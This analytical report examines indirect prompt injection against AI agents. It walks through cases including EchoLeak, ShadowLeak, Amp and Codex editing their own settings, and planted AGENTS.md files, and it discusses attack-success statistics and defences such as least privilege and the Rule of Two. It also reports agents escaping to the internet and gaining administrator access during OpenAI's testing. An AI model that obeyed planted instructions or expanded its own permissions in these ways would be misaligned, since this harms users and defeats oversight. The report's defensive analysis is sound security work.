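In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct an attack that the company Aim Security devised against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read any email or file its user can. The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email leads Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loads the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server. The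 attack depends on the employee using Copilot but doesn't require her to click anything.

Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, and the attack had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter that removes outside links from answers, and its rule about which servers the app may load images from. Aim found a weakness in each. Nobody's access rights changed, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Reddy and Gujral still call the result "full privilege escalation", which is true only if "privilege" means the outsider's authority.

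EchoLeak supports the argument less clearly than the encrypted addresses do. Checks stood between the model's decision and the loss, and a single email was enough only because Aim had already found a flaw in each one. The iPhone attack similarly relied on a chain of separate flaws.

Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, about a month before Aim published its findings, and reported no known use against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August 2025,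 and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

At least two attacks from 2024 had already used prompt injection to extract data from AI products in use, although Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case. Both are among the eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses. One worked against an earlier version of Microsoft's Copilot but needed the victim to click a link. The other planted a false memory in ChatGPT's Mac app, which from then on sent the user's conversations to the attacker. It also relied on an image, but an invisible one.

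### Eleven attacks on shipped products

The paper lists which of five security principles each of the eleven attacks broke. In its table, all eleven broke secure information flow and six broke least privilege. The text adds a seventh breach of least privilege, because the ChatGPT app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't call for it.

The argument requires only that an agent has permissions the attacker lacks, not that it has more than it needs. Finding excess permissions in only six or seven of the eleven cases therefore does not weaken it. One of the cases without excess permissions involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. A user asked it to look into a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report led Operator to another website where the user was logged in, and Operator copied her personal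 details from that site into a form on the attacker's page. An agent that uses the web for someone must be able to open pages and fill in forms, so trimming Operator's permissions would not have been easy.

The category is broad, which makes the count of eleven out of eleven less striking. It covers secrets leaving the system, but in at least one case the paper also applies it to an agent that accepted instructions from an unknown source. On that reading, every successful indirect injection breaks the principle by definition.

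In most of the cases, a secret did leave by a route the designers had overlooked:

- Claude Code read secret keys from a developer's files and sent them out through a network test. Anthropic required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers but had mistakenly exempted this one.
- Devin, another coding agent, had a tool for showing unfinished websites to testers. Text on a web page led it to use that tool to publish its whole file system.
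- Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, read a ticket in a company's task tracker and leaked passwords and cloud credentials. This worked only if the developer had switched off the approval prompts.

The paper calls these "real-world attacks", meaning attacks on real products. Researchers carried them out, and the paper reports no victims. Ten of the eleven come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog Embrace The Red is listed among the paper's affiliations. The sample therefore reflects what one skilled person chose to look for, and its proportions can't be generalized to all agents.

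### Attacks that needed more than the agent's permissions

As the paper describes them, eight of the eleven attacks used only the permissions the agent already had and required no conventional software flaw.

An attack on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting, an old web flaw that runs an attacker's code in a victim's browser. The code stole the victim's login token, which gave the attacker access to the account. In another attack, a command-line tool printed a model's output, which contained hidden control codes, and the terminal executed them. In both cases, conventional software executed instructions in a model's output, a defect that a programmer can find and repair.

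The coding agent Amp did expand its own permissions. It could edit the file listing the commands it was allowed to run without asking, and an injection led it to add the attacker's commands to the list. In the earlier notation, this moved actions from G into C. The paper compares the case to privilege escalation, but the attacker needed no flaw to start because editing the file was already an unchecked action.

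TrendAI's remaining experiment also depended on an old flaw. A support agent reached its database through a connector that was supposed to make all access read-only. The database held both login tokens and the comments that customers see under their tickets. A ticket led the agent to read the tokens, which it was permitted to do, and then write them into a comment, which the connector should have blocked. The connector allowed the write because of a flaw that Datadog, a monitoring company, had disclosed in August 2025. Docker, which distributed the faulty version, removed it after TrendAI reported it in January 2026. By then people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times.

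TrendAI argues that the flaw was harmless without an agent, because no employee would type the necessary command by accident. This is partly right, since an agent will try commands that a fixed program never issues, and so can expose flaws that nobody could reach before. But the set-up is a little odd, because the agent's job included posting replies to customers, which a read-only connection can't do. A shop whose agent had an ordinary reply tool would have lost its tokens even if the connector had no flaw. TrendAI also concludes that none of its three attacks violated a policy, but this one did, because the connector's read-only rule was a policy and the agent broke it.

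The unauthorised release of Cline, a coding tool, in February 2026 began with a prompt injection that compromised an agent. This was the first of several steps that led to the token for publishing new versions of the software. The case only partly supports the argument, because the agent's own permissions explain only how the attack began.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a different incident, which involved no attacker and no manipulated input. During internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They had access to a shared service for fetching software packages and used it to reach the rest of the internet. Unlike the support agent, they expanded their own permissions. The case falls outside this report's argument,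 but it shows that a company may have to worry about an agent's permissions even if no stranger can write to the agent.

### Instagram accounts for the asking

Between about 17 April and 31 May 2026, attackers used the permissions of Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts on a large scale. The assistant helped users who had lost access to their accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), an attacker would ask it to link someone's account to an email address that the attacker controlled. The system then sent a password reset link to that address. The attacker could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

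The hacked accounts included the Obama White House account and one belonging to a senior official in the US Space Force. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports from a legal filing that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* adds that Meta considers this an upper bound, because some requests may have come from the real owners. Meta doesn't know what the attackers looked at in the accounts. Meta's later filing contradicts early coverage, such as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, which reported that two-factor authentication gave no protection.

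These attackers were the assistant's own users. They openly asked for something they had no right to, without hiding anything in a document, much like the employee who asks for everyone's salaries in Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy. Whittaker writes that they tricked the chatbot, but Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to compare the new email address with the one on file. Although Meta has reasons to defend its product, this explanation is plausible. It is also unflattering, because it means Meta had connected a chatbot to account recovery without a working check on the email address.

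If Meta is right, the case strongly supports the argument about missing checks but only weakly supports the argument about manipulation. Even a model that injected text could not fool might have forwarded a polite request for a reset link.

The Instagram attackers gained more than the stranger in the shop would. The stranger can act only through the agent, so he loses access when the shop switches it off. The Instagram attack didn't need to raise anyone's permissions, but it gave the attackers working passwords, so each could then log in as the owner without further help from the assistant. An action that hands out credentials is therefore more dangerous to leave unchecked than it appears.

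### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an indirect attack it had found on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that the attack was a plain text file called AGENTS.md. Developers use files with this name to tell coding agents how to work on a project. This one looked like dull engineering guidelines but was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious software package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

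Nobody knows how the file got there, but the researchers suspect a web page, because websites can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they don't require approval for a text file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

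The researchers then tested the file, mostly with a harmless package in place of the malicious one. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Like Amp, it had permission to change the rules it worked under. It first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session would also run the attacker's command.

The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. About half the time, Claude Code changed a setting to send its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. They used a captured token to take over the account. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the file on the customer's machine stole the tokens, but Help Net Security's more detailed account makes clear that the researchers' own file did. The real attack tried to install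 one package and failed.

Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in an AGENTS.md file and in the add-on files that give them new skills. The attacker put his instructions where the agent looks for them, and there was no check on who had written them.

In another test from 2026, researchers used text that was already on companies' websites. Some websites now publish a guide for AI agents, in a file called llms.txt, which may name software to install. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the researchers examined the sites of defence contractors, large technology companies and other big firms. The guides on 120 of these sites named packages or web domains that nobody had registered, perhaps because of a typing error or an abandoned project. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages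 that would report back when they ran.

The first report came within an hour, from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen others followed. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) cites the experiment as a reason not to trust coding agents yet. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary practice than most demonstrations, because the companies using the agents didn't know about the test. The agents had permission to install software, and they installed a stranger's package because they followed careless but not malicious instructions on a website. Premise 3 should therefore be read slightly broadly, because an attacker can benefit from text that somebody else wrote if he controls the thing it refers to.

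The table compares the main cases. The rights column lists the permissions each attack needed to work and leaves out any passwords or tokens the attacker gained as a result.

| Case | What the agent read | Permission it used | Result | Did anyone's rights have to rise? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted addresses, 2026 | Support ticket | Change customer records | All email addresses unreadable | No | Demonstration |
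| Passport check, 2026 | Text in a passport image | Read and write all records | Other customers' details shown to the attacker | No | Demonstration |
| "Read-only" database, 2026 | Support ticket | Read login tokens | Tokens posted in a comment | Yes, the agent's, through an old flaw | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Read an employee's emails and files | Confidential details sent out | No, but three safeguards had holes | Demonstration on a live product |
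| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Read an inbox and open web pages | Inbox data sent out | No | Demonstration on a live product |
| Amp, 2025 | Injected text | Edit its own settings | Attacker's commands ran | Yes, the agent's, by its own edit | Demonstration on a live product |
| Instagram, 2026 | The attackers' own requests | Start a password reset | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | No | Real attack |
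| AGENTS.md file, 2026 | Instruction file | Install software | Blocked before installation | No | Real attempt |
| Unregistered packages, 2026 | Websites' guides for agents | Install software | Harmless packages ran inside companies | No | Live experiment |

### Attempts on the open web

Only two rows of the table involve real attackers, and only one of those records a loss. To find out whether criminals were trying indirect injection more widely, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of known injections, used a Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, and checked the results by hand.

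Most of what they found on first search was harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. (Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that it too had seen hidden instructions on live sites. Unit 42 opened its article with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, which is itself an instruction to any agent that reads the page.)

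Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away, including one whose text led agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of texts aimed at stealing data and several that tried to delete the files on a user's machine, but it judged these crude and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

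That figure supports the claim that interest in these attacks is growing, but it doesn't show that anyone lost anything. It counts planted texts, whether or not an agent obeyed them. It is also a relative increase, and Google doesn't say how many malicious pages there were at the start. The search could have missed attacks because it covered few social media pages and relied on familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid.

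Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another was written to delete what looked like a backup folder, and a third to direct donations to the attacker's payment page. But the ten also include a hidden request for a poem about corn, and a text whose author wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and mention cows. A text written to obtain a secret key also mentions a flag, the usual prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a game.

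Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection and that in every case "a real-world action executes". The evidence doesn't support the second claim, because he shows what the pages contained but identifies no agent that followed the instructions and no victim who lost money. He also infers from similar wording on several sites that some attackers share tools. That is possible, but people copying a joke from one another would also produce similar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers both studies, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

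Sewani is more convincing when he says, as Surapani and colleagues do, that the danger grows with the agent's privileges. If an agent had a saved payment login and no spending check, the PayPal text could cost $5,000 the first time it worked.

Google attributes the crude attempts to attackers weighing effort against likely gain. Injection used to be difficult, and the systems it compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable and attackers use their own agents to prepare attacks. The AGENTS.md file, which appeared six months after Google's study, was much more carefully made than anything Google described.

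Some losses may also have gone unnoticed. In the ShadowLeak attack, the request that sent out the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer's monitoring software would have had no record of it. In EchoLeak, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

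## How often one input succeeds

The recorded attacks show that text can change what an agent does, which is enough to support premise 4, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. TrendAI's researchers went through seven versions of a ticket before one worked reliably, and people who write about a successful attack seldom list the attempts that failed. A shop deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds needs an estimate of p, the chance that a malicious input succeeds. The best evidence comes from tests in which researchers attack the same model hundreds or thousands of times and count the successes.

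### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate depends heavily on its denominator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives two rates for each test. Two of the tests used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario consisted of a task for the agent, a place for the planted text and a harmful action that the attacker wanted.

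With the model's extended reasoning ("thinking") switched on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios (33%), but in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios (7%). In that computer-use scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded.

Many benchmarks report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts at a scenario. When k is 1, this is the rate per attempt. In Shade's test, k is 200, so the rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. A rate of 2% within 15 attempts is therefore much better for the defender than a rate of 2% per attempt, but news reports often omit the number of attempts.

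### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is old enough to be history, but its figures test the formula well. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula then predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, whereas the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some of the results in Anthropic's July card show the same pattern:

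| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates each time because it applies one average success rate to every scenario, when the rates actually differ. For example, a model that is immune in a third of scenarios and is compromised by 7% of attempts in the rest would also have an average of 4.7%. An attacker would succeed in 34% of scenarios within ten attempts and in 67% within a hundred. Further attempts would achieve almost nothing, since only the immune scenarios would be left.

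This invented mixture gives results close to the real figures for Opus 4.5, but so would other mixtures, or an attacker who kept trying variations on one bad idea. Differences between scenarios can only lower the result relative to the formula, though an attacker who learns from failed attempts can raise it again.

The 63% figure for a hundred malicious tickets is an average across agents, so an individual agent's risk can be higher or lower. In the invented mixture, a third of agents would never be compromised, and each of the others would have about an even chance of being compromised within the first ten tickets. A shop that runs one agent with one set-up can't tell from the average which kind it has.

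### The laboratories' figures for 2026

Success rates vary greatly with the type of task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios, so in three scenarios all 200 attempts apparently failed even without safeguards.

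Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Contestants in public competitions write injections against leading models, and Gray Swan keeps attacks that work on several of them. The attackers' aims include leaking private data, destroying data and making payments. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company.

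The figure for Opus 5 more than doubled, to 4.8%, in Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 because the test had changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests now also sent some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the lowest among other companies' models, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

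These comparisons favor models that did not take part in the competition behind the benchmark, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models that did. Anthropic now leaves the participating models out, which makes the comparison fairer. But it also means that the published rates measure how often attacks succeed against models they weren't written for.

Anthropic has since announced Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). The newest comparison across companies comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15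 attacks, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download and run either model, which appeals to companies that want to keep customer data on their own machines. A shop that chose Nemotron over Gemini 4 Argon for that reason would face a rate about forty times as high, before adding any safeguards of its own. (Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, which evidently did its own model no favours.)

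OpenAI announced on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had scored 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). On those numbers, 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked, hundreds of times the share of direct ones. That is a problem for agents, whose work is largely reading what other people have written. The 2.87% is close to the 3.1% for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the earlier figure comes from Gray Swan's benchmark, so comparing the two doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

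The success rate also depends on settings, such as whether the model's thinking is turned on. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models think. In the corrected computer-use test, 3.57% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking off and 0.18% with it on. A company that turns thinking off to save money could make its agent much easier to fool, though the difference in the coding tests was far smaller.

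### The zero in 129 browser scenarios

The Decoder reported a July result in which the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 as a browser agent had fallen to zero across 129 scenarios, and called it a big deal.

The zero success rate was measured on Opus 5 with "auto mode" on. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Without these safeguards, and with thinking on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs with the probes, so the zero is closer to what a customer would experience. But it measures the model and its safeguards together, and it is partly due to the classifier, which blocks the resulting action without stopping text from changing the model's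 choice. The classifier therefore bears on premise 2 of the argument, and the 3.70% is the better measure of premise 4.

Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, if the 129 were a random sample of what the product will meet. Anthropic instead chose environments with high-quality attacks that the agent was sure to see, which makes the result more impressive. On the other hand, Anthropic's later version of the test, with 110 scenarios, reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7 on newer models. Fable 5.1 with auto mode again had no failures, and Fable 5 had one. Neither test measured how auto mode would fare against someone who had spent a month practising on it.

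### Whether dearer models resist better

In the paper that audited agent frameworks, Mellafe Zuvic also compared 27 models. Attacks succeeded at an average rate of 0.603 on cheaper models and 0.189 on flagships, the models that companies sell as their best. That is about three times as often on the cheaper models, which a shop might well choose for a routine task like sorting tickets.

One researcher made the comparison using one set of tests, and an average over a price class is a weak guide to any particular model in it. Anthropic's July results show the opposite pattern. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model. The averages are a reason to be suspicious of a cheap model, but a shop would do better to look up the results for the model it plans to use. Even the flagships' average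 of 0.189 is well above most, though not all, of the per-attempt rates in Anthropic's own cards, which is another reason not to apply a rate from one test to another.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low rates above come from attacks that were developed on other models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. They built attacks to suit each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

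Models have improved a good deal since then against attacks that already exist. Against attackers who adapt, the evidence is much less encouraging. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the following results with thinking on, again with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that fell | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
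|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 | 34.09% | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 | 15.76% | 35 |

In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its coding attempts on Opus 5. The probes still stop most attempts on three of the four models, but an attacker with 200 tries succeeds at least once in nearly every scenario.

When a request appears to involve hacking, a filter meant to prevent misuse sends it to Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test went through Opus 4.8 in this way, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter therefore made the agent more vulnerable to manipulated documents. Anthropic says that it is working on how its classifiers interact. The result for the 2,826 requests may overstate Fable 5.1's own resistance, because the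 filter may have removed the most effective attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. Attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 on requests that those models answered themselves.

Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how his target is set up, and repeated attempts may give him away. Those limits apply to the stranger, who can't see the shop's standing instructions and whose repeated tickets may make an employee suspicious. They apply less to attacks on a coding agent that anyone can buy, because an attacker can install the same product on his own computer, test as many attacks as he likes in private, and publish only the text that works.

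The ordinary version of Shade, an adaptive attacker, was also optimised directly against the 14 computer-use scenarios, but it succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. In February, coding had looked safe and computer use dangerous, but the order is reversed with the newer models and the stronger coding attacker. Nobody has yet published results for an equally strong computer-use attacker, so it is unclear whether the computer-use scenarios are harder to break.

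Developers have responded by automating the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models before their wider release. It learns through self-play, in which an attacker is rewarded for writing text that makes a defender misbehave, and the defender is rewarded for resisting. As the defender learns to resist the current attacks, the attacker has to find new ones, which the defender then trains against. OpenAI says it did this because human testers can't keep up and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests.

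Self-play is a sensible answer to Nasr and colleagues because the defender no longer trains only on past attacks. But the defender learns to resist the attacks its training partner generates, and an outside attacker may find others. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that a model identifies the speaker largely by style.

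The main conclusion from 2025 still holds. Defences that look nearly perfect against known attacks can fail badly against someone who has studied the defences. The effort needed to break them has changed since then. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### One page and 10,000 readers

The tests measure repeated attempts at one target, but an attacker can also make one attempt at each of many targets. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds 0.1% of the time. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing planted text, and each has that same chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is ten.

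This holds whether or not the agents' failures are correlated, because expected values add in both cases. Correlation affects only how the successes are distributed. If the agents fail independently, the attacker is almost certain to compromise at least one, since the chance that all 10,000 resist is about 1 in 22,000. If they all run the same model and react identically, the page has a 99.9% chance of compromising none and a 0.1% chance of compromising all 10,000. Real agents fall between these extremes, since many share a model but differ in their instructions, tools and tasks.

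An attacker would prefer agents that react identically, because he could try a thousand texts on his own copy of the model and put only one that works on the page. The 0.1% success rate is an average over many attacks, most of which fail, so it doesn't measure how often an attack chosen this way would succeed.

Anthropic overstates the risk when it writes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it". By Anthropic's own figures, a typical attack from the benchmark would compromise about one in a thousand Fable 5.1 agents. The statement is true only of an email that works every time. Safeguards, differences between agents, and model updates make such an email harder to write.

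### Where low rates help

Low success rates weaken the argument most when few strangers can reach the agent and it can't do much harm. If a shop's agent resisted attacks as well as Fable 5.1 did on the benchmark, a stranger who sent fifteen malicious tickets would have about a 1% chance of succeeding, and the shop could block him after the third odd ticket. If the worst he could get was a single $200 refund, most shopkeepers would accept that risk, just as they already accept a higher one from stolen credit cards.

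The same 1% success rate is much more worrying if the agent can refund every order in the shop or disclose the whole customer database. It should also worry a company whose agent has a million users, because some of them will open a planted page today. If each user's agent meets one attack, and 0.1% of attacks succeed, the company can expect a thousand victims. Making the model ten times more resistant is well worth the money, but the company can still expect a hundred.

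Anthropic's rates also count only cases where a model followed a planted instruction. They leave out false facts, which misled GPT-5.2 far more often than commands did in tests by Choi and colleagues. For example, a message from a stranger who says his lamp arrived broken, when he never received one, contains no instruction for the agent to resist.

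## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

A shop has little control over p, because it chooses among the models on sale and relies on other people's tests of how well they resist manipulation. But it decides what its agent may do, which determines L(C), the worst loss that the agent's unchecked actions could cause. Every way of reducing that loss makes one of the argument's four premises at least partly false, and also stops the agent from doing something useful.

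### Fewer and narrower permissions

Least privilege reduces the permissions an agent holds that an attacker lacks. The shop's agent can look up all 10,000 customers, but to answer a ticket it normally needs only the record of the customer who filed it. If the shop's application identifies that customer from her login and lets the agent's tools reach only her record and orders, a ticket that manipulates the agent exposes one customer's record instead of 10,000, and that record normally belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same restriction for a furniture retailer's chatbot.

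This restriction also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. A woman who received her lamp as a present can't get help from the agent, because the order is in her brother's account. The agent also can't detect that forty other buyers of the same lamp have complained. An employee has to handle both problems.

The shop can also limit how often the agent pays. If the payment system refuses the 21st refund in any hour, the agent can lose at most 20 × $200, or $4,000, an hour until someone notices. Assume again that each customer has one order on which the agent could refund the full $200. The two changes then have these effects:

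| Set-up | Records one ticket can expose | Refunds one ticket can cause | Refunds all tickets together can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 10,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| With the hourly cap | 10,000 | $4,000 an hour | $4,000 an hour |
| With access to the ticket's own customer only | 1 | $200 | $2 million |
| With both | 1 | $200 | $4,000 an hour |

The cap limits losses much more if somebody monitors the refunds. With the cap alone, the agent could still pay out the whole $2 million in 500 hours, about three weeks. If an employee reads the refund log every morning, the worst loss is a day's refunds, or $96,000. At the illustrative 1% chance of success used earlier, the expected loss is at most $960. Checking the log every hour would lower that maximum to $40.

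The cap can also delay refunds for honest customers. When a badly packed batch of lamps goes out, the 21st person to complain in an hour has to wait. A malicious customer could use up the cap on purpose to hold up everyone else's refunds.

Credentials can be limited in time as well as in scope. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes granting a permission only when a task requires it and revoking it straight afterwards. It also mentions one-time access to sensitive information, and a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. In that mode, OpenAI's Operator couldn't have copied its user's personal details from a logged-in page, but it couldn't have managed her bookings either.

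Giving a key a short lifetime mainly hinders someone who steals it and wants to use it later. A manipulated agent can do its damage in seconds, while the key is still valid, so limits on what the key can do matter more. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that revoking permissions after each task works poorly for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox. The user must either approve the same access every day or leave it in place.

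### Dangerous combinations

Some safeguards restrict combinations of abilities instead of individual permissions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Willison's advice is mainly for people who connect tools to an agent themselves. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, but it can't protect a combination of tools a user has assembled. Sometimes one connector supplies all three features. GitHub's official MCP server could read problem reports from strangers, open private code, and publish proposed changes where the strangers could see them. Loading an image, as in EchoLeak, also counts as sending information out.

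Avoiding the trifecta rules out some ordinary requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email assistant asked to reply to a message with the information its sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. This requires all three features, because the assistant has to read an outsider's message, search a private inbox and send a reply.

The trifecta covers only stolen data. In TrendAI's experiment with the encrypted email addresses, nothing left the company, but its customers could no longer log in. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this kind of damage as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

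- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes something or communicates with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must validate them.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair, and each pair removes a different premise of the argument. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details must ask before it books anything. A research assistant that reads any website and fills in any form runs in a browser without the user's logins, so it has little access that an attacker doesn't already have. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from authors the company trusts.

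The shop's agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' tickets, opens customer records and pays refunds. Under the Rule of Two, the shop couldn't leave it to answer tickets overnight without an employee, though running unattended is a large part of the reason for having it. Meta concedes that the rule fits some popular uses poorly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive.

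The rule is also too lenient in places. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed it because it covers changes as well as theft, but in a comment on that article he objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe". He is right, because an agent that reads customers' suggestions and edits the shop's public help pages might have no private data, yet a stranger could get it to replace the shop's telephone number with his own. Meta's text is more careful than its diagram, since Meta promises there only to avoid the worst consequences of an injection.

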